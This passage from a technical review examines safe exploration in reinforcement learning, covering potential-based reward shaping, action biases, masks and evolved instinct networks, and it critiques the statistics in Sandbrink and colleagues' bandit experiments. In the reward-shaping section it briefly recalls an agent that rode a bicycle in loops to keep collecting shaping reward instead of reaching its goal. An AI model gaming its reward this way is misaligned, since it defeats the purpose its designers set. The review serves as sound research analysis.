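where n is the number of actions. K_T grows with each update, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, the strength of the correction and the overlap between the features of s* and those of the visited states. With ten actions and K_T = 3, the limit is 0.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent at the start. A robot that has rolled off several low doorsteps, and received a penalty each time, might therefore be unlikely to roll off its first staircase.

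Zabounidis and colleagues regard this effect as a fault. In the games they studied, the "descend" action is useless except on a staircase, where the agent needs it to make progress. By the time the agent reaches a staircase, it may hardly ever try to descend. The same generalisation can protect the robot or hold back the game player, depending on whether the features separate safe states from dangerous ones. This generalisation also requires the agent to have made and survived some earlier mistakes.

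An intrinsic reward can create such mistakes by penalising steps that are harmless in themselves, as the best reward in Singh and colleagues' experiment penalised thirst. If the penalty begins two moves from the stairwell, the robot gets its first warning when only one in sixteen random pairs of moves would take it over the edge. After that, it is less likely to come so close. So a reward that arrives after an earlier, harmless action can help even a model-free agent avoid its first fall. The ten-action problem is the hardest case for a reward because no harmless steps lead up to the harmful one.

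A designer can also let the agent keep values from earlier training. If the value for going left starts at −10 because simulated robots fell there, a greedy robot goes right on its first trip. Zheng and colleagues instead start each lifetime with a random policy, to see how much knowledge a reward alone can hold. Sandbrink and colleagues start with a table of zeros because they want to study agents with a naive value function. Part of the bias's advantage over a reward therefore comes from the choice to start with an untrained learner.

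### Rewards that are equivalent to starting values

For one family of rewards, we know exactly how a later reward compares with a value present from the start. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to speed up learning, but careless additions can change what the agent learns to do. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recall an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal but instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting its shaping reward.

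In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), like a height on a map, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential after each move:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent can't accumulate extra reward by going around a loop, because it loses on one part of the loop what it gained on another. Under standard conditions, the best policy with the extra reward is also best without it.

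Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One starts with values Q and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both take action a in state s, receive reward r and arrive in s′. Their first corrections are proportional to these errors:

$$\text{shaped: } r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

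$$\text{unshaped: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

The potential Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it comes out of the maximum and the two lines are equal. Both tables change by the same amount. The same argument applies at every later step, as long as both agents have the same experiences, so the tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference doesn't affect the ranking of actions within a state. Greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax agents choose with the same probabilities in either case.

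A reward that arrives after every move has the same effect as values installed before the first one, which seems to undermine the before-or-after distinction. But neither version protects the agent on its first choice. In the ten-action problem, the unshaped agent starts with the same value, Φ(s), for all ten actions, so the risk is still 10 per cent. At the fork, a very low potential at the bottom of the stairs doesn't help either, because left and right have equal values until a fall carries the low potential back to the fork. To protect an agent, a signal has to distinguish between the actions available now, which a potential that depends only on the state can't do, whether it is used as a reward or as a starting value.

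The equivalence holds only under conditions that *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict. The paper also notes that some forms of shaping provably speed up model-based learners. This makes sense because a planner can look one move ahead and find the low potential before it acts. Wiewiora himself suggests that shaping may still be useful in continuous state spaces, where there is no table of starting values.

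Starting values also matter with reward shaping, because even perfect shaping leads an agent to try bad actions unless those values are pessimistic. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a 25-by-25 grid with a perfect potential, the true value of each state. With that potential, the reward plus the change in potential is exactly 0 for the best action in any state and lower for worse actions. If the agent's value estimates all start at zero, the best action looks no better than a bad one it hasn't tried, so the agent keeps trying bad ones. If they start slightly below zero, the first good action it finds has a higher value than the rest, and the agent stays with it.

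### Look-ahead advice

In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) let the potential depend on the action as well. This scheme, look-ahead advice, pays γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) after each move. The learned values now approach the true ones minus Φ(s, a), an amount that varies between actions, so an agent that ranked actions by learned value alone could choose wrongly. To correct for this, the agent adds the potential back when it chooses:

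$$a=\arg\max_a\,[\,Q(s,a)+\Phi(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose the added term is −5 for the lethal action and 0 for the other nine. If all learned values start at zero, a greedy agent will not pick the lethal action on its first choice. This protection comes entirely from the added term, which acts as an action bias. As the agent gains experience with an action, the shaping reward moves the learned value so that the sum of that value and the bias approaches the true value, gradually cancelling out the bias. But this happens only for actions the agent tries. If −5 was a mistake, a greedy agent that always rates another action higher will never correct it.

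The correction an agent applies when choosing an action has to match the signal it receives afterward. Behboudian and colleagues examined a 2015 method that learns a potential from arbitrary advice while the agent is learning. Its designers left out the correction because they reasoned that the potential started at zero, but Behboudian and colleagues proved that the agent must add the current potential, not the initial one. In a four-square grid with advice to move away from the goal, the uncorrected agent never settled on the best route. The corrected agent did, but it learned more slowly from good advice than an agent with no advice.

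*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) extends the idea beyond agents with value tables to policy-gradient and actor-critic agents, the types that Zheng and colleagues used.

### Mixing, adding and masking

Sandbrink and colleagues' weighted average limits what a bias can do. Since π_int(a) cannot be less than zero,

$$\pi_{agent}(a)\ge(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{ext}(a)$$

The bias network cannot reduce an action's probability below (1 − α) times the learner's own. To reduce the probability of the lethal action from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, α must be 0.99. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 choices, α must be about 0.999, which leaves the learner in control of one choice in a thousand. The learner can lower its own probability of choosing the lethal action through experience, but if it is epsilon-greedy, that probability never reaches zero. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5,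 each choice keeps at least a 0.5 per cent risk of death, or about 39 per cent over 100 choices.

The agent can instead add the bias b(a) to its action scores before the softmax:

$$\pi_{agent}(a)\propto e^{(Q(a)+b(a))/T}$$

Here T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Adding a bias to an action's score multiplies the action's weight, so a strong negative bias can nearly veto it. With b = −5 on the lethal action and T = 1, its weight is e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0067 against 1 for each of the nine others, and its probability is 0.0067/9.0067, or about 0.07 per cent. The protection depends on the size of the bias relative to the temperature and the learned values. At T = 5, the same bias leaves a risk of 3.9 per cent. If the learner wrongly values the lethal action 5 points above the rest, the bias cancels and the risk returns to 10 per cent.

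A mask removes the action altogether, however highly the learner values it. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces the action's score with a huge negative number such as −100,000,000. If four actions have equal scores, masking one lowers its probability from 0.25 to practically zero and raises the other three to 0.33 each.

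Stronger protection makes it harder for the agent to correct a mistake, such as a bias against the best of the ten actions. For that case, the last two columns of this table show how long an agent takes on average to try the best action while the agent's values remain uniform, and how often it chooses that action after learning that it is worth 10 and the others 0. All rows use a softmax at temperature 1.

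| Method | Lethal risk, first choice | Lethal risk, ten choices | Choices until first try, if the bias is wrong | Share of choices after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later penalty only | 10% | 65% | 10 | over 99% |
| Mixing, α = 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 20 | 50% |
| Adding −5 | 0.07% | 0.7% | about 1,300 | 94% |
| Masking | 0% | 0% | never | 0% |

With mixing, the agent discovers the error quickly, but the error keeps affecting its behaviour because the bias still controls half of its choices. The reverse error, in which the intrinsic policy always picks the lethal action, is worse because the agent then takes that action at least half the time, even if the learner's own values are correct. With adding, the agent discovers the error slowly but recovers almost completely, provided that the action is good enough to outweigh the bias. It would still choose an action worth only 1 more than the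 others about 0.2 per cent of the time. A masked agent never recovers, and a faulty mask that misses the lethal action and bars four safe ones raises the risk of taking the lethal action from 10 to 17 per cent.

These figures apply to discrete actions, each with its own probability. For continuous actions such as steering, a system can blend the actions themselves, as the instinct networks discussed later do.

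### Penalties and masks in practice

Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with masks in a small strategy game where agents had to harvest resources. Many possible orders were invalid, for example because they were addressed to an empty square. Some agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid order, while others had a mask that removed most invalid orders before the agent chose. The experiment directly compares signals before and after the choice, but because invalid orders did no harm, it measured how well agents learned rather than how safe they were.

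On the smallest map, masked agents and agents with a penalty of 0.01 both scored 40. On the largest, where only about 0.3 per cent of random choices picked a usable unit, masked agents still scored 40, while penalised agents averaged no more than 0.5 at any penalty size tested. Even on the smallest map, agents with a larger penalty of 1 stopped addressing invalid units but also harvested nothing. Each result averages only four runs, though the gap between masked and penalised agents on the largest map is very large.

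If a bias is added to a policy-gradient agent, the updates have to use the probabilities that the agent acted on. When Huang and Ontañón chose actions with the mask but calculated the updates without it, agents needed 49 per cent of the training steps to solve the largest map, up from 18 per cent.

They also removed the mask after training. On the two largest maps, the score fell to about 17, and the agents selected invalid squares at least 150 times in games of at most 200 steps. Zabounidis and colleagues explain that this happens because a masked action produces no learning signal, so the network never develops features that distinguish states where the action is valid from states where it isn't. They trained an additional output to predict which actions were valid, counting any action with a catastrophic outcome, such as walking into lava, as invalid. Agents scored 43.2 with the predicted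 mask and 43.9 with the true one. This suggests that an agent can learn from a mask to avoid accidents without experiencing them, if the mask is correct during training.

Behboudian and colleagues handle unreliable advice by gradually phasing it out. In their method, PIES, the agent learns values from extrinsic reward and keeps the advice in a separate table. It chooses actions by adding the two, with the advice weighted by ξ, which falls from 1 to 0 over a fixed number of episodes. Agents found the best route in the four-square grid even with bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in two larger tasks. But the researchers tuned the phase-out period to the quality of the advice. In the four-square grid, 5 episodes worked best for bad advice and 50 for good. An agent with only one life could not tune the period this way, because it could not know whether its advice was good or bad.

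Fading the advice is also dangerous when it concerns a lethal action. Suppose the advice puts −5 on that action, and every familiar action has a learned value of −1. The lethal action's learned value is still 0 because the advice has kept the agent from ever trying it. Once ξ drops below 0.2, the lethal action has the highest total and a greedy agent takes it.

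## What has been shown for a learned bias on action choice?

The calculations so far assumed a bias and worked out how well it would protect an agent. Sandbrink and colleagues trained one across simulated lifetimes and tested it on three versions of the ten-armed bandit, a standard problem from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. None of the arms was dangerous. The bias clearly helped when the same arm was good in every lifetime, but the other results are weaker than the published statistics suggest.

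### Two learners behind each choice

The agent chooses among ten arms 100 times, and those 100 choices are its whole lifetime. Two learners contribute to every choice.

The extrinsic learner is a Q-learning table with one entry per arm, all starting at zero. After each choice, it moves that arm's entry a fraction 1/N(a) of the way towards the payout, where N(a) is the number of times the arm has been tried, so each entry equals the arm's average payout. If an arm pays 0.6 and then 1.0, its entry is 0.6 after the first try and 0.8 after the second. In the task where payouts change during a lifetime, old payouts would distort a plain average, so the learner uses a fixed learning rate of 0.1.

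The intrinsic learner is an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, with 64 memory units and ten outputs that give a probability for each arm. At the end of a lifetime, the agent discards the table but keeps the network's weights. The outer loop adjusts those weights with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Training took 500,000 lifetimes, or 50 million choices. During the first half, the network also received a gradually shrinking bonus for spreading its probabilities across the arms, to discourage it from settling on one too early.

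The agent averages the two sets of probabilities with equal weight (α = 0.5) and samples its action from the result. The weight stayed fixed throughout the agent's lifetime, though the researchers suggest that it could fall with age or that the outer loop could learn it.

Unlike a learned reward, the network's output affects even a new agent's first choice. If favouring some arm at the start of a lifetime tends to lead to low returns, REINFORCE makes the network less likely to favour it at the start of later lifetimes. REINFORCE can also treat the Q-learner as part of the environment, so the outer loop doesn't have to differentiate through the Q-learner's updates.

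### Why the network receives actions but not rewards

In the first two tasks, the network's only input is the arm the agent chose on the previous step. Because the network doesn't receive the rewards, the bias fits the researchers' narrow definition of intrinsic motivation, and learning each arm's reward is left to the table. A recurrent network that received the rewards could learn to solve the bandit alone, which would make the table redundant.

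The network can still get some information about the payouts from the agent's past choices, because half of those choices come from the table. Suppose the table has settled on arm 7. If the network spreads its half evenly, the agent picks arm 7 in 55 per cent of choices and each other arm in 5 per cent. Frequent choices of arm 7 are then a good sign that it has a high payout, and a network that favours the most frequent choice can raise arm 7's share towards 100 per cent.

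The trained network's behaviour fits this explanation. It spread its probability over the arms early in the lifetime and later concentrated on one, which the paper describes as a shift from exploration to habit. UCB does the opposite, because its bonus for an arm shrinks relative to the others each time the agent picks that arm. This kind of habit can be unsafe. If the table favours an arm that usually gives a high reward but occasionally kills the agent, the network will favour it too, unless deaths in earlier lifetimes have trained it not to.

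In the third task, the network does receive the payout from the last choice, so that it can detect a change.

### Scores on the three tasks

In the stationary task, each arm's reward level comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and stays fixed for the whole lifetime. In the second task, arm 1 gives a reward of about 10 in every lifetime, and the other nine arms' reward levels come from the same distribution as in the stationary task. In the third task, the reward levels can change after any choice, with a probability called the volatility.

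The researchers compared their agent with two hand-designed rules of the same strength as the learned bias: epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.5, and UCB with the same weight. The table gives average total reward per lifetime. The standard errors are across five trained networks for the learned bias and across 100 test lifetimes for the rules.

| Task | Learned bias | UCB | 0.5-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 87.7 ± 25.9 | 72.9 ± 3.8 | 59.9 ± 3.7 |
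| Arm 1 always good | 999.9 ± 0.36 | 908.2 ± 3.2 | 532.7 ± 9.1 |
| 10% volatility | 47.0 ± 0.5 | 43.0 ± 5.0 | 20.0 ± 5.0 |
| 20% volatility | 32.0 ± 0.5 | 33.0 ± 4.0 | 18.0 ± 4.0 |
| 50% volatility | 12.0 ± 0.2 | 7.8 ± 4.0 | 17.0 ± 5.0 |

In the stationary task, the best of ten arms gives an average reward of about 1.54, so an agent that knew the best arm from the start would collect about 154 over its lifetime. A 0.5-greedy agent with the same knowledge would collect only 77, because its random half yields nothing on average. The learned agent's average is above that ceiling, as expected if the network eventually chooses the same arm as the table. But the 0.5-greedy baseline is weak, since the ceiling with ε = 0.1 is about 139. Giving each bias the same strength is a fair way to test whether a learned bias uses half the choices better than a random or UCB bias does, but it is still unknown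 whether the learned bias would beat a well-tuned simple rule.

The second task gives the best evidence for the method. UCB tried each of the nine poor arms at least once and lost about 90 points doing so, which accounts for nearly all its shortfall. The learned agent skipped those trials because its network favoured arm 1 from the first step. The outer loop had therefore learned a bias that was useful before the agent had any experience.

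Still, the score of 999.9 is slightly too high to be explained by the network alone. A table makes half of the first choices, and its ten values are all zero at that point. If the table broke that tie at random, the agent would miss arm 1 on 45 per cent of first choices and lose at least 4.5 points per lifetime, many times the standard error of 0.36. So the table probably chose arm 1 as well, perhaps because the program broke ties by taking the lowest-numbered arm, a common default. In that case, the good arm happened to be in the position that an untrained table chooses first. If a lethal arm were in that position, the same agent would have at least a 50 per cent chance of dying on its first choice, whatever its network had learned.

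The learned agent had mixed results on the third task. It came first at 10 per cent volatility, but was slightly behind UCB at 20 per cent and behind the 0.5-greedy rule at 50 per cent. Its training covered volatilities from 0 to one third and from two thirds to 1, which excluded the 50 per cent level. The researchers write that its performance fell less steeply than UCB's as volatility rose, but the two declines were almost identical, at 35.0 and 35.2 points. The 0.5-greedy rule lost only 3 points.

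### Problems with the statistics

The researchers compared the agent with each rule using a one-sample t-test. The statistic t is the agent's average lead over the rule divided by the standard error of that average. With five networks and a one-sided test, t must exceed about 2.1 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

For the stationary task, the paper reports t = 17.08 against the 0.5-greedy rule and t = 17.06 against UCB. The leads are 27.8 and 14.8 points, so a standard error of 25.9 gives t values of only 1.1 and 0.6. A misprint in the standard error cannot alone explain the mismatch, because both comparisons use the same five networks and the first t value should therefore be almost twice the second.

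The test possibly mixed units, comparing the agent's total over 100 choices, 87.7, with the rules' averages per choice, 0.599 and 0.729. A single standard error of about 5.1 would then closely reproduce both reported values. With all scores on the same scale, that error gives t values of about 5.5 and 2.9, so the agent would still beat both rules, though less decisively. If the correct error is 25.9, neither lead can be distinguished from chance. An error that large would also mean a standard deviation of about 58 between networks, so some training runs must have worked far better than others. The workshop version by Sandbrink and colleagues repeats the same figures, and the five networks' individual scores would be needed to tell which error is correct.

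For the second task, by contrast, the t values of 1,167.4 and 229.1 both imply a standard error of about 0.40, close to the reported 0.36.

In the third task, a one-sample test treats each rule's score as exact, even though the score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. The learned agent's leads over UCB at 10 and 50 per cent volatility are about that size or smaller, as are its deficit to UCB at 20 per cent and its loss to the 0.5-greedy rule at 50 per cent. Only its leads over the 0.5-greedy rule at 10 and 20 per cent are clearly larger.

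The reported test for that loss gives t = −18 and p = 1.0, as expected from a one-sided test when the agent does worse. Yet the researchers include it among the results they cite as evidence of their agent's "enhanced capability" to adjust to volatility. The workshop version omits the average scores for this task and keeps only the t and p values, so the loss is easy to miss.

### No arm was dangerous

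Sandbrink and colleagues write that the second task shows their system can model "instinctive responses such as fear and innate attraction". The network favours arm 1 from the start, which can reasonably be called attraction, but fear is an extrapolation because no arm was reliably bad.

The researchers also conclude that the learned signal yields safe exploration policies. But in the stationary task, the agent loses only about 1.5 points on average each time it tries the worst of the ten arms, and it can easily earn those points back. Every lifetime lasts 100 choices whatever the agent does. The tasks did not define any violations, so the researchers had none to count.

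Attraction to a good arm can protect an agent indirectly. An agent that averages 999.9 almost never pulls the other nine arms, so it would almost always survive if one of them were lethal. This protection requires an action that is safe and rewarding in every lifetime, which the stationary task lacks. There, the agent has to sample the arms to find a good one, and discouraging a single try of a bad arm would do little to improve the outer loop's objective.

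The experiments also did not test the argument about timing, because UCB and epsilon-greedy both influence the agent before it chooses, as the learned bias does. A test would need an arm that ends the lifetime and a second agent whose network, trained on the same lifetimes, supplies a reward after each choice. Researchers could then count each agent's deaths.

### The case for a separate bias

The researchers also keep the bias separate for reasons unrelated to safety. The separation leaves the learned values free of intrinsic reward and lets an observer compare the two sets of probabilities to see how far each source of motivation pushed the agent towards a choice.

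The bias also determines which entries in the table the agent fills in. At the end of a lifetime in the second task, the table almost always contains an accurate value for arm 1 and zeros for the other nine arms. The agent never tried those nine, but an observer would need the counts N(a) to distinguish them from arms that give no reward.

Sandbrink and colleagues also accept lower performance. They expect that a policy trained across lifetimes, with access to rewards and full control of the choice, would score higher on the same tasks, much as Zheng and colleagues found when they compared learned rewards with RL². There is good reason to expect this, since *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) notes earlier work showing that a recurrent policy trained across related tasks can learn to explore from reward maximisation alone. Sandbrink and colleagues did not run this comparison,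 which would be important for safety because such a policy also acts before the first outcome and does not leave half its choices to an untrained table.

Kai Sandbrink, the paper's first author, says in his Future of Life Institute profile that the original project was specifically about encouraging safe exploration. He describes the published paper as a variant that focuses on human development, and says he is supervising a student at EPFL, a Swiss university, on extensions. His *publications* page lists no such extension, and no follow-up paper, public code or independent replication appears to have come out by October 2026.

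### Earlier studies that counted bad actions

Two 2019 studies had already trained a signal on earlier tasks and used it to steer a new agent's exploration. Both measured how often the agent took bad actions, so they are more informative about safety in some respects.

Garcia and Thomas (2019), in *A Meta-MDP Approach to Exploration for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, used an architecture very close to the later one. The agent starts each new task with a fresh policy. It takes an action from an "advisor" with probability ε and otherwise follows its own policy. The advisor carries over from task to task, and an outer loop trains it to maximise the reward over the agent's lifetime. The policies are mixed in the same way as in the later architecture, with ε in place of α, except that ε shrinks as the agent gains experience. In their tests on new tasks, ε started at 0.8 and fell by 0.5 per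 cent per episode.

One test problem used a simulated creature with eight thrusters, each on or off, which gives 256 possible actions. Many of these are useless because opposite thrusters cancel out. On five unseen tasks, agents with a trained advisor chose useless actions less often than agents that explored at random. This shows that a learned bias can steer a new learner away from a whole class of bad actions, although the useless actions here were harmless.

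A driving simulation came closer to testing safety. Garcia and Thomas adapted a policy that worked for one car to eight others with different masses and steering limits. They counted the episodes each car needed before it could drive for 1,000 steps without leaving its lane. For the first half of the cars, while the advisor was still learning, the average was 42 episodes with an advisor and 12 without. For the second half, it was 5 with an advisor and 18 without. Each failed episode presumably included at least one departure from the lane, so the advisor probably caused many driving errors while it was learning, which is acceptable only in simulation, and prevented a smaller number once trained.

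*Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) uses a learned bias to reject actions. The agent first learns several tasks in one environment, such as reaching different goals in the same maze. For each action in each state, it calculates how much worse the action is than the best one available, and how consistent this is across the earlier tasks. Moving into a wall is bad whatever the goal, so it scores high on both. The agent assigns negative rewards to consistently bad actions and uses these rewards to learn a separate value table, called the prior. On a new task, the agent checks the prior before taking an exploratory action. If the action's value is below average for that state, the agent rejects it with probability ρ and draws another at random, repeating this until it accepts one.

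The researchers derived how much this reduces the risk. Compared with ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration, the probability of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

$$1-\frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C-U)}{|A|-U}$$

where |A| is the number of actions, U is the number of unsafe ones, and C is the prior's correctness, the share of unsafe actions it recognises. Take ten actions with one lethal, and ρ = 0.95, the value they used in all three of their environments. A perfect prior reduces the risk of a random exploratory choice from 10 to 0.5 per cent. With C = 0.9 the risk is about 1.6 per cent. That is far better than an equal mixture, which can only halve the risk. But they keep ρ below 1 so that the agent can eventually try everything, and even with a perfect prior, 100 exploratory choices at 0.5 per cent add up to a 39 per cent chance of death.

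In a 21-by-24 maze, agents with the prior hit obstacles less often and learned faster than the same agents without it. In a small island world, agents with the prior stepped into the water less often. They also had fewer collisions in a Safety Gym task with 12 hazards, though that result comes from only three runs. In the same task, PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained learner that receives an explicit signal for each violation, was much safer than the agent with the prior but worse at reaching the goal.

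The prior was learned from earlier agents' experience in the same environment, including their collisions. When the researchers moved most of the maze's obstacles two squares up and to the right, the old prior did not help in learning a new one and slightly increased the initial error.

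## Can evolved instinct networks stop dangerous actions?

In Grbic and Risi's Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks, a method for agents with continuous actions, an instinct network corrects the movements that a policy network proposes. The policy learns during the agent's lifetime, while only evolution can change the instinct network. In a small navigation task, agents with both networks reached their goals and explored with almost no safety violations. But agents that evolved without an instinct network explored just as safely, and the instinct network protected a policy much less when the two had not evolved together.

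### Blending two movements

The policy network proposes a movement in two dimensions, with Gaussian noise for exploration. The instinct network receives the same observations and has two outputs. One is a movement of its own, and the other is a suppression signal s, with a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension. The agent carries out a blend of the two movements:

$$a_{final}=s\odot a_{policy}+(1-s)\odot a_{instinct}$$

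The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each dimension separately. The policy has full control over dimensions where s is 1, and the instinct has full control where s is 0.

Suppose the policy proposes (0.08, 0.02), which would take the agent to the right into a hazard and slightly upwards. The instinct network outputs s = (0.2, 1.0) and the movement (−0.1, 0). The two parts of the final action are then

$$0.2\times0.08+0.8\times(-0.1)=-0.064$$

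$$1.0\times0.02+0\times0=0.02$$

So the agent moves left instead of right, and its upward movement is unchanged.

The blend also reduces the policy's noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, this falls to 0.01 in the horizontal direction. The agent would move right only if the policy proposed more than 0.4, which is six standard deviations above the largest average it can output. A strong instinct therefore comes close to a veto. Unlike the fixed weight in Sandbrink and colleagues' mixture, s can change from place to place, so the instinct can override the policy near a hazard and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

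Averaging movements can itself be dangerous. If the policy steers left around a pillar and the instinct network steers right, an even blend drives the agent straight into the pillar. The blending rule doesn't prevent this, so the two networks need to produce compatible movements.

### How evolution scores a lifetime

The outer loop is a genetic algorithm with a population of 480 candidates. Each candidate specifies the policy's starting weights, the amount of exploration noise, the learning rate and the weights of the instinct network. The algorithm evaluates a candidate on four goals, one after the other:

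1. The policy begins with its evolved starting weights. The agent makes 2,000 exploratory moves in episodes of at most 20, and the program counts its violations.
2. PPO updates the policy's weights once. The instinct's weights stay as they were.
3. The agent runs one more episode without noise, and the program adds up its reward.
4. The program restores the policy's starting weights and moves on to the next goal.

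A candidate's fitness is the sum of its final-episode rewards and the penalties from its exploration. The next generation consists of the single best candidate, unchanged, and copies of the best tenth of the population with small random changes. One generation takes 480 × 4 × 2,000 = 3.84 million exploratory moves.

Unlike the scores used to train the learned rewards described earlier, this score counts violations that happen while the agent is still learning, so a candidate that explores recklessly has low fitness even if its final episode is perfect.

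The PPO update uses the probability of the policy's own proposal, not that of the blended movement. This is valid because the policy drew the proposal from its own distribution. The update treats the instinct as a part of the environment that pushes the agent away from hazards. As with the masks that Huang and Ontañón tested, the policy may learn little about how to avoid hazards by itself.

### Four goals and four hazard zones

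The agent starts at the centre of a flat map and can move up to 0.1 units in each dimension per step. The goals are at (±0.45, ±0.45). The reward at each step is the negative of the agent's distance to the current goal, with a further −10 if the agent is inside one of four hazard zones. The agent observes its own coordinates and the readings of eight range-finders that detect the zones, but it must learn where the goal is from the reward. Entering a zone does not end the episode, and each step inside one counts as a violation.

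An agent that never left the centre would stay 0.64 units from the goal for 20 steps and score about −12.7 in an episode. With nothing in the way, an agent that went straight to the goal would score between −1 and −2. Reaching the goal therefore adds about 11 points, while one step in a hazard zone subtracts 10. Over 2,000 exploratory moves, even one violation per thousand moves would subtract more than reaching the goal adds. In the run that Grbic and Risi show in detail, evolution accordingly first produced agents that avoided the hazards but reached no goals, and only later generations also reached goals.

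The task was easier because the hazards were in the same four places whichever goal was active, and the range-finders could detect them. The networks also received the agent's coordinates, so evolution could build in a map of the dangerous areas. The tests used the same four goals as evolution had, so they show how safely an agent adapts to a familiar goal on a familiar map.

### What each network contributed

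Grbic and Risi compared the full method with four alternatives. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, each followed by its spread. Goal-distance scores closer to zero are better.

| Agent | Violations | Goal-distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 ± 0.2 | −3.9 ± 1.5 |
| Meta-learning without an instinct | 0.03 ± 0.16 | −11.3 ± 10.4 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 75.9 ± 48.3 | −13.3 ± 2.4 |
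| Evolved policy, instinct removed | 8.6 ± 2.0 | −8.2 ± 0.37 |
| Evolved instinct, random policy | 33.4 ± 6.6 | −13.7 ± 2.2 |

The full method had almost no violations and the best score. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this by claiming that its agents avoid colliding with any of the zones. A two-page version, *Safer reinforcement learning through evolved instincts* (2020), refers more accurately to minimising collisions.

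Plain reinforcement learning is a weak comparison because those agents started with random weights and had a single update, after which they scored slightly worse than an agent that stood still. Their 75.9 violations reflect how often near-random movement enters the zones, not how ordinary reinforcement learning would do with more time. The counts are also hard to turn into rates. The paper describes this test as about 40 episodes and as 4,000 moves, but 40 episodes of at most 20 moves would make at most 800.

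In the second row, evolution optimised only the policy, and the agents were as safe as those with an instinct network. The difference between 0.03 and 0.05 is too small to be meaningful. Safe exploration therefore seems to come from the outer loop's penalty for violations. Evolution could store the resulting caution either in the policy's starting weights or in a separate network.

The instinct added a reliable way to reach the goals. Without it, agents scored −11.3 on average with a spread of 10.4, which is possible only if some runs scored far below −12.7. The hazard penalty is the most likely cause. Grbic and Risi write that these agents could not consistently reach the goals without colliding, so the violation count probably covers only exploration, and some agents that had explored safely probably ran into a hazard in the final episode. The PPO update may have damaged the caution stored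 in the policy's weights. An instinct network would avoid that problem because PPO never changes it, but the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

Grbic and Risi also halved the output of the policy network in the agents without an instinct, after finding that this improved their results significantly. At half speed, an agent can still reach a goal in nine moves and loses only about 1.4 points from the slower trip, so the halving doesn't explain the gap of 7.4. On a map without hazards, the agents without an instinct evolved faster. Evolving two networks together apparently makes the search harder and helps only when there are hazards to avoid.

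The last two rows test each network without the other. Random policies with the instinct had 56 per cent fewer violations than plain reinforcement learning, which used the same random initialisation and initial noise. That is a real protective effect, but 33.4 violations is still several hundred times the figure for the full method. Grbic and Risi conclude that the instinct alone can steer a random policy away from hazards, which seems generous. The evolved policy without the instinct did better, with 8.6 violations. Some of that advantage may come from less noisy exploration, because evolution could adjust the evolved policy's noise, while the random policy's noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. Grbic and Risi do not report the evolved value.

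A made-up example shows why an instinct might fail with a new policy. Suppose the evolved policy usually proposes moving right by 0.04 at a spot near a hazard. The instinct outputs s = 0.5 and a movement of −0.05 there, so the result is 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005, and the agent stays out. A different policy proposes 0.1 at the same spot. The instinct's output doesn't change, because it depends only on the agent's observations. The result is now 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025, which takes the agent into the hazard. Maps of the evolved instinct are consistent with this explanation. Near the zones, it redirected the policy's movements without completely suppressing them, so a redirection large enough for one policy may be too small for another.

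### An instinct trained on a single task

*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) describes an instinct redesigned to protect policies it had not been paired with before. The instinct network now receives the policy's proposed movement as well as the observations, so it can correct a dangerous proposal more strongly than a harmless one. A single number m between 0 and 1 replaces the separate suppression values, and the final action is m times the policy's movement plus (1 − m) times the instinct's.

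They also dropped the outer loop, which they considered too computationally demanding. The instinct learns on one Safety Gym task, in which a simulated robot travels to a goal that moves each time the robot reaches it. In the first phase, PPO trains a policy with no hazards present. In the second phase, the researchers freeze that policy, add 24 hazard zones in a grid and train the instinct, also with PPO. The frozen policy heads for the goal without avoiding the zones, so the instinct has plenty of collisions to learn from. For a new task, the researchers discard this policy, freeze the instinct and pair it with a policy with random weights.

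This is transfer learning rather than meta-learning in the usual sense, because the instinct's training never measures how well a new policy learns under its supervision. It also requires much less training. The second phase took about 65 million moves, roughly the number used in 17 generations of the earlier genetic algorithm.

The instinct's reward at each step is

$$r_{instinct}=(1-hH)\,m\,r_t\,D$$

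Here r_t is the progress towards the goal, h is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise, and H and D are constants, which Grbic and Risi set to 100 and 15 after a search. Suppose the robot gets 0.02 units closer to the goal with m = 0.9. Outside the hazards, the instinct's reward is 0.9 × 0.02 × 15 = 0.27. If the instinct interfered more, with m = 0.5, the reward for the same progress would be only 0.15, so the reward favors interfering less. Inside a hazard, the factor 1 − 100 = −99 turns the 0.27 into a penalty of about 26.7.

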